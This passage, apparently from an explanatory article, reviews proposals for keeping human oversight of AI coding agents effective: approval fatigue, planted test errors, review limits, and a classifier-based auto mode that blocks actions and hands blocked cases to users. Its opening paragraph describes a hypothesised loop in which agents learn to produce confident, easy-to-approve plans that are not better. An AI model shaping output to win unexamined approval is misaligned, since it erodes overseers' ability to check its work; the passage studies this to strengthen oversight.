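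That addition describes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. A tired user approves a confident plan that is easy to skim without checking it, the system records a success, and later versions of the model produce more plans like it. The plans become easier to approve without becoming better, which tires users less but also gives them less reason to think. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a coding agent.

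They propose six kinds of support, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them:

| Kind of support | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Friction at chosen moments | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; choose whether and when to see its output; answer questions such as what would change your mind; verify an action before a consequential step |
| Better choice of decisions | Set limits within which the agent can act alone; review related changes as a batch; let software check what needs no judgement; use interfaces that direct attention to risks |
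| Monitoring of the oversight | Track review times, disagreement and requests for evidence; plant known errors; check whether the agent's style changes as users tire; audit past decisions; have another agent watch for lapses |
| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI; learn which errors to expect; learn to notice your own inattention |
| Workload | Compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
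| Design of the job | Choose qualified reviewers who don't benefit from approval; reward careful review instead of volume |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can make up for too many approvals in a working day. Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that approval from inattentive users is a poor signal for building them.

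The proposals draw on research in other fields, and the paper doesn't test them on coding agents. Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people to record their own view before each command would add a step to prompts they already click through. Reviewing a batch of changes as a diff, a display of the lines added and removed, has some indirect support. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests to read passwords or other secrets. Those developers may simply be more careful, and a batch review comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

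Planting known errors is the easiest proposal to try, since Anthropic's study did almost exactly that. A company could occasionally insert fake dangerous commands into its developers' approval prompts and measure how many the developers catch during real work. The fakes might also keep people alert, because prompts would no longer almost always be harmless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

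Mitchell and colleagues' list includes automatic checks and limits on what an agent can do alone, and auto mode uses both. The two sides disagree more about what the person should do afterwards. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer started an agent at ten in the evening and it ran until five in the morning. If the classifier blocks such an agent three times in a row, the system asks the user to take over. The user then has to judge a case that the agent couldn't resolve, after hours of not seeing the work. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem, and having fewer prompts doesn't solve it. A short record of what the agent had tried and what the classifier had blocked would at least give the user something to check.
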